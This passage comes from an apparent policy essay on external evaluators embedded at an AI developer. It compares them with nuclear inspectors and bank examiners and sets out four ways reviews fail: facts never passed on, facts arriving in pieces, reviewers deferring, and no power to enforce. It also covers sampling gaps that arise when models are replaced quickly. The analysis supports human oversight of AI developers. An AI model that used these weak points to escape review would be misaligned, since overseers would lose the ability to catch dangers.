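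Reviewers were involved at every stage, and the outside adviser was nominally independent. The adviser had not read the material it already had, so more access would have done little. But the people who wrote the case lacked knowledge that only the crews and mechanics could supply about how an old aircraft leaked and how its fuel system behaved in use. Haddon-Cave recommended short, readable cases written by the people who run the system, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. Among accidents, this one provides the strongest evidence for what Feakins and colleagues call paper safety. An AI developer that hires consultants to write its safety case, and a second firm to approve it, could repeat this arrangement.

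### Two failures of bank supervision

Bank examiners can ask for almost any document, and teams of them have worked on site at the largest American banks for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had not done more. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed. His confidential 2009 report, which later became public, described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own managers. One interviewee thought that new members of the on-site teams began to take the bank's side within weeks.

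If that is even roughly right, rotating examiners after several years can't prevent deference. Deference also came from within the New York Fed, not just from the banks. An examiner may raise a doubt, hear from a colleague that the bank has a good explanation, and learn that people who don't press the point are the ones who advance. Beim recommended hiring people willing to disagree, even if they were disruptive. His evidence is interviews with people looking back on a crisis, which describe a culture but don't measure its effect. The statistical studies of bank supervisors suggest that nearby examiners still reduced risk on average, so deference makes closeness less useful but doesn't necessarily cancel its benefit.

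Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 illustrates a different failure. The Federal Reserve's own review, published the following month, found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but spent time gathering more evidence while the problems grew. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had criticised how it modelled the effect of rising interest rates and were preparing to lower one of its ratings.

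The review also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was after its assets had roughly tripled in two years. But they knew enough to demand faster changes, and had the legal powers to do so. On 9 March, customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day, leaving no time for further supervisory letters.

### Four ways for a review to fail

These cases involve four kinds of failure, and most of the cases involve more than one. A reviewer may never receive a fact, may receive it in pieces, may have it but defer to the company's interpretation, or may understand the danger and still not act.

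| Failure | Clearest example | What embedded access can do | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told | Boeing's simulator result | A lot, if the evaluator can search records and speak privately to staff | An employer other than the developer |
| Told in pieces | MCAS; the signs at Davis-Besse | Something, since the evaluator can collect the missing pieces | Time to put them together, a current description of the whole system, and access to specialists |
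| Knew but deferred | Beim's account of the New York Fed | Little, and daily contact may make it worse | Fresh reviewers, and managers who reward disagreement |
| Knew but did not act | Silicon Valley Bank | Almost nothing | The power to require changes, or to tell somebody who has it |

Access is the most direct remedy for the first failure. An evaluator who can open the folder of test results doesn't depend on the developer's choice of which to send. Access would have worked at Davis-Besse in 2001, when the NRC received pictures instead of the videotapes. But NRC inspectors already had the legal right to see the tapes, so access helps only if somebody knows that the material exists and has a reason to look. An inventory of tests and training runs would also help evaluators know what exists.

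Reviewers need access, but access is far from enough when information arrives in pieces. A practical precaution would be to give one evaluator the job of reading everyone's notes on small anomalies, including those nobody thought worth reporting. At Davis-Besse, that person might have considered the rust, the clogged filters and the deposits together. The job would take time away from testing, and most of the anomalies would turn out to be harmless, so it would be tempting to drop it shortly before a model release.

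Deference is harder to address because the people affected may not notice it. Before asking the developer for an explanation, the evaluator could write down what would count as a satisfactory one. If the developer says that an unauthorised login came from a badly sealed test environment, the evaluator should already have decided to ask for the network logs. A colleague from outside could then check whether the evaluator asked for them. FirstEnergy's explanations of its leaks were also plausible, and its staff seem to have believed many of them, but inspections in 1999 had already failed to find the leaks the company blamed.

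The last failure concerns enforcement and has little to do with information. Once an evaluator has found a danger and told the developer, the review is done, and the result depends on who can compel a change. The NRC could close the plant, but it still compromised on the shutdown date. A legal power is therefore useful only if its holder is willing to accept the consequences of using it on incomplete evidence, and the evidence is nearly always incomplete.

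### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared the METR team it hosts with bank examiners. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag in October 2026 that the comparison is unfavourable to Anthropic. He said that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever they could not get to. He still preferred the arrangement to none, and regarded it as a pilot that Anthropic should expand as its models become more capable.

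The largest difference is legal. American law gives bank examiners their right of entry, and Charnock and colleagues cite similar provisions for nuclear plants and meat producers. METR's right comes from an agreement with Anthropic, and METR can't order the company to change anything. Illinois has moved towards a legal duty with a law that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. But a developer that hires its own auditor can still look for a lenient one.

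METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, for example, could not read the 31 findings on the examiners' list. If Anthropic doesn't act on a problem, METR can put public pressure on the company by publishing, which partly substitutes for legal power. This works less well when the evidence is too sensitive to publish or when the public can't judge how serious the problem is.

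Krell's objection about numbers is weaker than it sounds. If each of the six METR staff works 1,800 hours a year at Anthropic, the total will be 10,800 hours, more than four times the hours the NRC devoted to an average single-reactor site in its Midwestern region in 1999. A nuclear plant may produce several hundred problem reports a month, and two resident inspectors can't read everything there either. Any team reviewing a large organisation has to sample, even a much bigger one.

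The number of people matters more because METR has to do work that nuclear inspectors don't. The inspectors check a well-understood machine against written requirements, with support from specialists at regional offices and headquarters. METR has to design many of its own tests while it reviews the company's. Krell didn't estimate how many people would be enough, and nobody else seems to have done so. A better measure would be how many of the developer's important claims the team checks for itself each quarter. METR could publish that figure along with the claims it had no time to check.

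Rotation is also difficult with six people. Anyone who leaves takes months of knowledge about the company's systems, and few outsiders could take over quickly. Replacing two people a year would give an average stay of three years and always leave four who know the systems. Choosing replacements before anyone leaves would help avoid gaps like those between inspectors at Davis-Besse. Because deference set in so quickly at the New York Fed, it would also be sensible for some METR staff who never work on site at Anthropic to review the team's conclusions. They would again need permission to see the evidence.

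Banks and nuclear plants have settled standards, such as capital ratios and leakage limits. AI lacks them, as Cotra described, which makes METR's verdicts easier to dispute and harder to enforce. But a settled standard can also make reviewers stop looking. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the cavity was 0.025 gallons a minute, one fortieth of what the NRC allowed from unidentified sources. A reviewer without a threshold has to ask what a small sign means. Developers and evaluators should probably treat any early AI thresholds as reasons to investigate, never as proof that anything below them is safe.

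The comparison with AI is weakest on speed of change. Suppose a team can examine a fifth of a company's important systems in depth each quarter, chosen at random. It would have a 97% chance of examining a particular system at least once in four years, which is about how long the corrosion at Davis-Besse lasted. If the company replaces an AI model after three months, the chance of examining that model falls to 20%. Choosing the riskiest systems first would help, but the team could misjudge the risks, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did. An AI developer can reduce the problem by keeping old checkpoints, logs and access settings, so that evaluators can still investigate a model after it is replaced.
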